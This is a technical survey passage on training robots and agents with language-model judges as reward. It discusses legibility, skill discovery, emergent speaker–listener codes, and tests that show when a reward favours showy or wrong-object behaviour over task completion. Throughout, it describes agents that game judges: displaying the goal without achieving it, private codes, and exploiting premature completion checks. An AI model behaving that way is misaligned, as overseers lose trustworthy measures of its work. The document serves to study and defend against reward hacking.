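Exaggerated movement helps people infer a goal, up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) report a study with 432 participants in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Some participants watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped it when they knew which one. On a score that rewards fast, correct answers, the legible (exaggerated) paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would give 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small compared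 with the variation between viewers.

Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. The direct path scored higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each imagined a different path. A judge deciding whether a robot is behaving normally may face the same uncertainty.

To limit the exaggeration, Dragan and Srinivasa kept the path's cost below a ceiling, β, and called the permitted paths a trust region. They tested seven versions of a dot's path on 297 people, from the direct one (labelled β = 0) to β = 320. Legibility peaked at β = 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people who saw only the first half of a path were more accurate and more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme. At β = 320, they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

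People thus came up with a "none of these" answer, which neither the formula nor a judge with a closed list has. Stranger behaviour can therefore keep raising the judge's score long after a person would have become suspicious.

The alternatives also determine which way the robot exaggerates. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because swerving either way would suggest a different goal. A designer can therefore discourage exaggeration by choosing alternatives on opposite sides of the true instruction, such as "put the red mug on the shelf above the sink" and "put the red mug in the cupboard below the sink".

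All of these paths had to end at the true goal, so the studies could not show a robot giving up on its task. They are still good evidence that optimising for recognition produces exaggeration. Later work often keeps the task fixed too. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) starts with policies already trained on their tasks and adjusts them so that an observer can tell them apart.

Without such a constraint, the formula doesn't require the robot to finish its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a legibility reward that penalises the agent at every step for the distance between the observer's belief and the truth. The penalty falls to zero once the observer is certain and right. From then on, the agent's penalty is no larger if it stands still than if it completes the task, so the designer has to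 add a separate reason to finish.

### Skills that differ without accomplishing anything

Research on skill discovery removes the task completely. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, which gives the agent a random label z at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the current state s. The agent's reward is

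log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q is the discriminator's estimate and p(z) is the same for every label. This is the PMI, with the label in place of the instruction and a single state in place of the trajectory.

This reward worked better than one might expect. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and some skills solved standard benchmark tasks that the agent had never been rewarded for. But the cheetah also learned to fall over, which is just as recognisable as running. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line.

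Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that "a slight difference in states" is enough to distinguish two skills. They therefore also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible, which pushes the skills apart. They proved that, on a simple grid, the best solution gives each skill an equal share of the squares, and the agent wanders within that share. In the kitchen, the equivalent would be an agent that stands in the left corner for B and the right corner for C.

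One of their experiments suggests that avoiding shared steps may be less of a problem than it seems. The agent started in a narrow hallway, where every skill looked the same, and could spread out only in the room beyond. It learned to walk down the hallway because the reward it could earn in the room made up for the steps that earned nothing. Similarly, an agent should be willing to clear the plates out of the sink if a large enough reward follows and it has explored enough to find that reward, though it may not be if it discounts later rewards heavily or its episodes are short.

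Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argue that methods like DIAYN often end up with simple, static behaviours because mutual information measures only whether skills are distinguishable, not how different they are. Two poses that differ by a few degrees can earn the full reward. METRA instead learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, and rewards movement in the direction given by the label:

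reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here s′ is the next state, and training limits each step to one unit of movement on the map. Over an episode, the rewards add up to how far the last point is from the first in the direction z. Moving back and forth therefore earns no net reward, and an agent can earn a large reward only by getting to states that take many steps to reach.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. It was the only one to discover varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that learned from camera images. The comparison supports their explanation of why agents trained with the earlier methods stay still. However, rewarding distance doesn't ensure that an agent completes a task. If the task is to put the red mug in a sink three steps away, the agent would earn more reward by carrying the mug into the garden.

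A frozen language-model judge is harder to satisfy than DIAYN's discriminator. DIAYN's labels have no meaning, and its discriminator is trained along with the agent, so it can learn to match any consistent difference in behaviour to a label. A frozen language model has already learned what "sink" means, and nothing in that meaning links the word to the left corner. DIAYN and METRA are therefore evidence of what the objective allows, but they probably overstate how often a frozen judge would reward distinctive behaviour that achieves nothing.

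### Speakers who make sense only to their listener

An experiment on language offers a closer comparison, because it used both a listener that learned with the speaker and a frozen one. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. Both earned a reward when the listener chose correctly. The message corresponds to the trajectory and the scene to the instruction.

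The frozen listener had learned from human captions. Once the speakers were trained, the researchers also tested each one on people. The table shows how often listeners picked the right scene from two similar ones, where guessing would give 50%. The first figure in each pair is for the listener that supplied the reward, and the second is for people.

| How the speaker learned | Listener that learned too | Frozen listener |
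| --- | --- | --- |
| From the reward alone, with no human language | 98%, people 50% | not tested |
| Captioner retrained on the reward, with a penalty for drifting | 79%, people 69% | 81%, people 75% |
| Captioning and the game at the same time | 94%, people 71% | 80%, people 68% |
| Choosing among 20 captions from an unchanged captioner | 92%, people 81% | 93%, people 86% |

The speaker that started without human language developed a nearly perfect code that people could not understand at all. In the other three rows, freezing the listener narrowed the gap between the listener's success rate and people's but did not close it. Even with a frozen listener, the two speakers whose wording could change did no better with people than the original captioner, which had no reward training and succeeded 78% of the time. The speaker that could only choose among ordinary captions did better than the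 original.

Without the penalty for drifting, retraining produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times, and the success rate with people fell to 62%. But a speaker and listener can also develop a code that uses fluent, true sentences. In another experiment, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the scene. In one case it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked the right scene, so the two had presumably agreed on some further meaning, such as a yellow hat.

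In this last setup, the gap widened as Lazaridou and colleagues trained more parts of the two networks. When only the speaker's choice of caption could change, people did slightly better than the listener (92% against 88%). When both networks' vision could change as well, the listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%.

A code of this kind is harmless for a kitchen agent if every behaviour available to it completes the task. An agent that picks up the red mug with its left hand as a signal still puts the mug in the sink. The code does harm when the agent can send the signal instead of doing the task. A speaker whose only task is to be understood never has to choose between the two.

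### Agents trained against language-model judges

No published experiment appears to show an agent learning to satisfy a language-model judge by revealing its instruction without doing the task. The comparisons with robots, skills and speakers make this failure plausible but do not establish how common it would be.

The most similar experiments found little sign of agents making their goal obvious instead of achieving it. Baumli and colleagues checked for reward hacking with their image-based contrastive score and found none. Wang, Brahman and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model, rewarding it according to how well a frozen judge could reconstruct the model's instruction. The model's average score on separate tests of reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following rose, which suggests that it learned more than how to reveal its instruction.

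Neither setting gives an agent much opportunity to make its goal obvious without achieving it. When the task is to open an app, opening it completes the task, and a long written answer usually has to address the question before anyone can infer the question from it. The risk should be greater for physical tasks with several steps, where the agent touches the right object long before it finishes.

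### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to multiply the contrastive score by a judge's estimate that the agent completed the task. If the estimate is 1 for R and 0 for X, their scores become 0.90 and 0. If the estimate for X is mistakenly 0.5, X scores 0.50 and still ranks below R, but it ranks above moving both mugs into the sink (M), which completes the task and scores only 0.43. A designer who considers M acceptable can give full credit for completion and use the contrastive score only to break ties.

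Multiplication also gives the agent a new incentive to fool both judges, since that now earns the most reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows how badly a completion check can fail when used alone. A vision-language model watched a simulated robot try to assemble a nut and gave a yes-or-no reward, but it often marked the task complete too early. The robot learned to collect more and more of this reward without ever completing the task.

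Simpler checks can be easier to exploit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, found that rewarding a model for mentioning certain keywords as evidence could create new shortcuts, whereas checking the meaning of the evidence helped to reduce them. A judge of kitchen tasks that looks for the words "mug" and "sink" in an agent's report of its work would risk the same problem.

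Another remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from its ordinary behaviour. Suppose training maximises the average score minus k times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. The best policy for B is then

new p(τ|B) ∝ original p(τ|B) × exp(score / k)

The table applies this to the kitchen agent, with the three-way choice as the score and a judge that keeps its original probabilities.

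| Strength of the penalty, k | Completes B (R or M) | Holds up the mug (X) | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 75% | 3% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 83% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 90% | 0.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the agent at first completes the task more often because it spends less time standing at the counter. As the penalty weakens further, X dominates. The average score rises with each row down the table, so a designer who chose by score alone would pick the worst setting.

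The penalty works here because the original agent does R 20 times as often as X. If it did X in 3% of attempts and R in only 1%, X would remain more common than R at every value of k. A trust region that rules out anything the original agent does in less than 5% of its attempts at B would exclude X, but it would also exclude success if the agent rarely succeeds. Human demonstrations, if they exist for the task, are a better standard of ordinary behaviour.

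A designer can at least watch for behaviour that is becoming stranger. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures a robot's legibility as the probability of its true goal given the motion so far, and its predictability as the average log-likelihood per step of the whole motion given that goal. In the kitchen, switching from R to X raises the three-way score for B from 0.90 to 1.00 but lowers the probability of the behaviour under B from 0.60 to 0.03. If legibility rises while predictability falls, the designer has good reason to look at recordings, although a clever new solution would produce the same pattern.

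Hiding the alternatives from the agent stops it from tailoring a display to them. If the agent knows that the only other option is the blue mug, it can signal its goal by showing anything red. But hiding the list doesn't prevent X, which reveals the object and the destination together.

Varying the list works better, as long as the pool contains an instruction that fits the display, such as "Pick up the red mug" (E). If the program always lists the original three instructions and sometimes adds E, R has a higher average score than X once E appears in about 12% of lists. Even a rare alternative can be enough, because E lowers X's score far more than R's. But as with a fixed list, someone has to think of E first, and the agent may then find a display that no instruction in the pool describes.

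Using several judges defends well against private codes. The code that succeeded 98% of the time with its own listener was useless with people, and a second, separately trained listener would probably have exposed it too. Taking the lowest score among the judges makes a code hard to learn, since it has to work on all of them. Using several judges protects much less against X, because X is real evidence for B and every competent judge will accept it. Judges trained on similar data may also share the same mistakes.

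Judging only the final state removes the reward for wide arcs, early hints and gestures that leave no trace. It also lets the agent take shared steps without losing reward. But X is itself a final state, with the mug in the air above the sink. The designer could rule out X in this form by requiring the agent to let go of everything and move its arm out of view before the judge looks. The agent could still arrange objects into a sign, for example by leaving the red mug on the counter with its handle pointing at the sink. And a judge who sees only the final state cannot tell whether the agent followed an instruction about how to act, such as "carry the red mug to the sink without passing the stove".

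## Testing whether the reward prefers completed tasks to generic behaviour

Before training an agent on a reward, a designer can check which behaviour the reward favours. The check requires recorded attempts with known outcomes, and the same judge, prompt and formula that training will use. For each instruction, the designer collects several attempts of every type in the table. The table's examples are for instruction B, "put the red mug in the sink".

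| Type of attempt | Example | What a high score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing | Puts the red mug in the sink | The reward works |
| Idle | Stands at the counter | The score depends on the scene, not the behaviour |
| Wandering | Walks past the mug and the sink | Having the objects in view is enough |
| Touching the object | Picks up the red mug and puts it back | Handling the right object is enough |
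| Wrong object | Puts the blue mug in the sink | The right kind of action is enough |
| Near miss | Leaves the red mug on the edge of the sink | The judge misses or ignores the final state |
| Over-doing | Puts both mugs in the sink | Side effects cost nothing |
| Reversed or frozen | A successful video played backwards, or one frame repeated | The objects and the video's length are enough |
| Showy | Holds the red mug over the sink and never lets go | Distinctiveness counts for more than completion |

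An untrained agent produces plenty of idle and wandering attempts. Showy attempts may be so rare before training that someone has to stage them. Reversed and frozen videos are the easiest to make but look least like an agent's real failures. This was a weakness of the tests by Lubana and colleagues.

The designer then scores every attempt under every instruction, in a table with a row for each attempt and a column for each instruction. Comparing scores within a column, as reinforcement learning does, shows whether completing an instruction earns a higher score than failing at it. Comparing scores within a row shows whether the judge can identify which instruction an attempt fits.

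### Separate figures for each type of failure

The next table shows how often a completed attempt at B in the kitchen example outscores each type of failure, using three scores from earlier sections.

| Score | Against standing still | Against the blue mug | Against holding up the mug | Against all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the behaviour, p(τ\|B) | 80% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
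| Three-way choice | 100% | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Partly normalized score, λ = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall figures for p(τ|B) and the three-way choice are similar, but p(τ|B) scores standing still too highly, and the three-way choice does the same for holding up the mug.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found the same problem with real judges. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with the reward model Robometer as the judge. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%. The overall figure is a weighted average:

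overall = w × (figure for wrong-drawer attempts) + (1 − w) × (figure for other failures)

Here w is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, about 0.17. The overall figure looked good because most failures were of other kinds, for which the figure was about 91%.

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%, which a designer tracking only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised success by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's measure.

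Wrong-drawer attempts became more common even though they scored slightly lower on average than successes (0.61 against 0.64). Most of the robot's early attempts achieved little, so the average over all attempts was 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same formula as the penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour. When the penalty is strong, a type of behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. The kitchen agent's average score for B is 0.66 before training, so a failure that scored 0.80 would at first become more common, even though moving the red mug scores 0.90. The designer should therefore report each type's average score and the agent's overall average, as well as how often completion scores higher.

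### Controls

All the clips should be the same length. Otherwise the judge may recognise successes by their duration, and any score summed over time will favour longer attempts.

**Wording.** Comparisons within a row need several wordings of each instruction, and a blank video to reveal any head start for common sentences.

Failed attempts should show the same objects as successful ones, for about as long. The wrong instructions should be possible to carry out in the scene but should not fit the behaviour. *CounterAlign* (2026) points out that instructions borrowed from other examples in the same batch can fit the behaviour when the tasks are similar.

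Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect the quality of the reward. Chen and colleagues found that putting TOPReward's completion question into the standard chat format lowered one measure of its quality from 0.95 to 0.50 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

That measure was the rank correlation between a video's scores and the order of its frames. It is 1 if the score always rises as the video plays, and 0 if there is no relation. Researchers often use it on successful videos, where progress generally increases with time. But a program that only counted frames would get a perfect 1 without using the images or the instruction, and it would give an idle agent the same score as a successful one. As Chen and colleagues note, a high correlation on successful videos therefore can't show that a reward depends on the instruction.

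### Matching videos to instructions

To test whether TOPReward does depend on the instruction, Chen and colleagues scored finished robot videos from 20 tasks under all 20 instructions. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal of the resulting table. They then applied Sinkhorn normalization, which adjusts a table until every row and every column sums to one:

1. Turn each score into a positive weight.
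2. Divide each row by its sum.
3. Divide each column by its sum, which usually means that the rows no longer sum to one.
4. Repeat the row and column steps until the numbers settle.

The diagonal mass is the average of the diagonal entries. It is 1 for perfect matching and 1/20 for a judge that ignores the instruction. An invented example has two videos, one of the red mug going into the sink and one of a window opening.

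| Stage | Mug video, mug instruction | Mug video, window instruction | Window video, mug instruction | Window video, window instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| After dividing the rows | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After dividing the columns | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Final | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before column normalisation, the window instruction scores higher than the mug instruction even on the mug video. Normalising removes this advantage, much as PMI removes the instruction prior, and gives a diagonal mass of 0.75.

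Normalizing each row can hide a fault that matters for training. If one video scored ten times as high as the others under every instruction, an agent could earn the most reward by behaving that way whatever it was told. The normalized table would look the same as if that video had ordinary scores, so the designer should also check the original columns.

The next table compares three judges on this test and two other tests. The figure for success against failure is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The last row shows what a program that counts frames would score if all the videos were equally long.

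| Judge | Diagonal mass | Success against failure | Correlation with time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOPReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.420 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | 0.376 | 0.965 | 0.864 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| Counting frames | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

TOPReward clearly responds to the instruction, which is consistent with the drop in its average score when successful videos were paired with instructions from other tasks. Its lead over Robometer is harder to interpret, because diagonal mass depends on how scores are converted into weights. Squaring every weight in the example would raise the diagonal mass from 0.75 to 0.90 without changing the order of the scores. TOPReward produces log-probabilities and Robometer produces a bounded prediction, so part of the gap may come from their different scales.

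Telling tasks apart and telling success from failure are different skills. Robometer was nearly as good as TOPReward at detecting success but much worse at matching videos to instructions. The smaller TOPReward model beat the larger one at matching but not at detecting success. The matching test contained only successful videos, so a model could do well on it just by recognising the objects.

Matching also gets much harder when the instructions are similar. Luo and colleagues had Robometer rescore 3,584 attempts at the drawer task under other instructions. Every type of attempt scored below 0.02 under "pick up the cup", so the scores distinguished the drawer task from an unrelated one. But they did not show which drawer was opened. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 when the instruction named the middle drawer and 0.75 when it named the top one.

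A simple contrastive score helps only if the judge can distinguish the instructions being compared. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one. The average difference was about −0.07 for attempts that opened the right drawer and +0.02 for those that opened the wrong one. The subtraction amplified the judge's errors, and a successful attempt outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 19% of the time, down from 58% before it.

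### Robots that follow the scene

Robot policies can produce generic behaviour that is more purposeful than standing still. In *DERAIL* (2026), researchers replaced every instruction in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with "remain still". Four of the five robot policies still completed the original task in 46% to 60% of attempts, and the fifth did so in 19%. When the researchers instead replaced the camera images with a plain colour, success fell to 2% or less for every policy.

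Part of the explanation is that policies can guess the task from many LIBERO scenes. In one group of ten tasks that share a scene, policies told to remain still completed the original task only 2% to 13% of the time. Fang and colleagues found that their robots often performed a familiar task instead of the one requested, and they attribute this to the same reliance on visual cues.

Training a policy to stay still did not make it stop in the middle of another task. *DERAIL* trained one policy on 100 examples of staying still, then gave it that instruction partway through other tasks. In all 50 trials, the gripper was at least 10 cm from its starting point 100 steps later. In a separate test, a policy that was approaching a bowl when its instruction changed to "remain still" picked up the bowl in 20 out of 20 trials. It still did so in 17 out of 20 with everything except the robot and the bowl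 hidden.

Generic behaviour can complete a task. A robot that always picks up the bowl succeeds whenever someone asks for the bowl. It should then get a full completion score, but its contrastive score would be lower. If each scene allows only one sensible task, neither the success rate nor the completion score will show that the agent ignores language, so the test needs scenes in which several instructions are possible.

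These experiments also suggest how to collect attempts for the test. The designer can instruct the agent to "remain still", or change its instruction halfway through a task. When *DERAIL* tested mid-task changes, three of the policies completed some other task in 15% to 18% of their failures. These failures are natural examples of competently completing the wrong task.

### Do the scores predict what training will do?

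Rahman and Wachs, in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, propose using three measures to check whether a reward ranks trajectories in the same order as their true performance. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the right order. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is that share minus the share in the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation compares each trajectory's position in the two rankings.

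These measures don't necessarily show that the reward follows the instruction. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Kendall's correlation was 0.98 both for the description "keep the pole upright" and for a description of a pole that had fallen over. The length of the attempts probably explains much of the correlation, because the true reward counts how many steps the pole stays up, and any positive score adds up to a larger total over a longer attempt.

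The result also depends on which trajectories the researchers include. For a simulated four-legged robot, the reward for "walking and balanced" had a Kendall correlation of −0.39 with true performance when the robot acted at random, and 0.59 when it had partly learned to walk. A test on an untrained agent may be a poor guide to how the same reward performs later in training, so the designer should repeat the test as the agent changes.

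Rahman and Wachs argue that if a reward preserves the true order of trajectories, any update that raises the average reward also raises average performance. This doesn't follow, because the averages also depend on how far apart the trajectories' values are. Suppose that doing nothing, picking up the mug and completing the task are truly worth 0, 0.1 and 1, and that the judge scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, which preserves the order. An agent that completes the task half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both scales. If it switches to always picking up the mug, its average score rises to 0.9 while its true performance falls to 0.1.

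In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested how much rewards for partial matches can harm learning. They used three rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions from game forums. Their agent already received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and they added a reward for following the instructions. This added reward came either from a program that compared the agent's behaviour with correct examples or from a trained model. In the table, learning speed is higher when the agent wins earlier and more often during training.

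| Reward for following instructions | Learning speed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Program: full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Program: half reward for partial matches, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Program: partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

A full match always earned a higher reward than a partial one, yet rewarding partial matches slowed learning sharply. When the order of instructions didn't matter, the agent kept following the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. Even the reward for full matches gave no statistically significant improvement.

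Partial credit does the most harm when it distracts an agent that would have found the solution without the extra reward. By contrast, an agent with no bonus for exploring never reached the goal on its own, but succeeded every time once the program rewarded full matches. In the easiest room, the trained model also helped the exploring agent learn faster.

Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate judges produce better robots. The strong correlation between accuracy and success in *RoboReward* came from judges at different stages of their own training, including one not trained for the task. Such a wide range of quality makes a strong correlation more likely, which may partly explain why Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a weaker one among more similar rewards. The best judge in Wu and colleagues' tests had a ROC-AUC of 0.950 on attempts by trained robots, but training with it raised success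 only from 55.6% to 58.9%, which is within the margin of error. Training with the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, however, so there was little room for any judge to do better.

Luo and colleagues' comparison of average scores has the best record so far. It correctly predicted whether a reward would increase wrong-object failures in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube was nearby. The check predicted more failures in one of three arrangements, and the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. The rate fell to zero in the other two.

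Using the check requires knowing which behaviours replace each other. The drawer robot could open the wrong drawer in place of any other behaviour, so opening the wrong drawer had to be compared with the average over all attempts. The stacking robot chose between two cubes, so stacking the wrong cube had to be compared with stacking the right one. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, how much more common a failure became had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between its average score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with how often successes outscored it.

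The check can also test a repair. Luo and colleagues used the simulator to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, made new images, and had Robometer score those instead. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the new scores increased wrong-drawer failures no more than training on true completion did. But for an instruction such as "put the red mug in the sink", this repair would also hide that the agent had moved the blue mug.

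### The comparison that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would train copies of the same agent on different rewards, keeping the judge, tasks and amount of training the same. The rewards would be the raw instruction likelihood, its logarithm, PMI, a pragmatic score and a contrastive score. The experiment would compare the results with a direct question about completion and with the simulator's record of true success. The simulator would also count each type of failure, using information that the judge never sees.

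The earlier calculations predict that the logarithm and PMI will produce equally good agents, apart from chance, if the algorithm compares attempts at the same instruction from the same starting scene. They also predict that the contrastive score will reduce idling but may increase showy behaviour, and that the pragmatic score will mainly reduce over-doing. The test should use the same scene for every instruction, so that an agent can't succeed just by doing what the scene suggests.

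This would be feasible in simulation. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 attempts for each training run, and five runs per reward were enough to detect a difference of 9 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures. Seven rewards with five runs each would take about 176,000 attempts.

Nobody appears to have published the full comparison. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* comes closest to testing raw scores against PMI. It trained agents with a reward that discounts an instruction if the judge often marks it as fulfilled, for example when the judge keeps detecting "climbing the ladder" during unrelated tasks. But it started from a similarity score rather than the probability of the instruction's text, and it estimated the discount from the agent's own behaviour, so the discount need not cancel as a fixed prior does. Lyu and colleagues used PMI to choose which recorded actions to learn from. Baumli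 and colleagues trained agents on a contrastive score but did not compare it with PMI or a pragmatic score.
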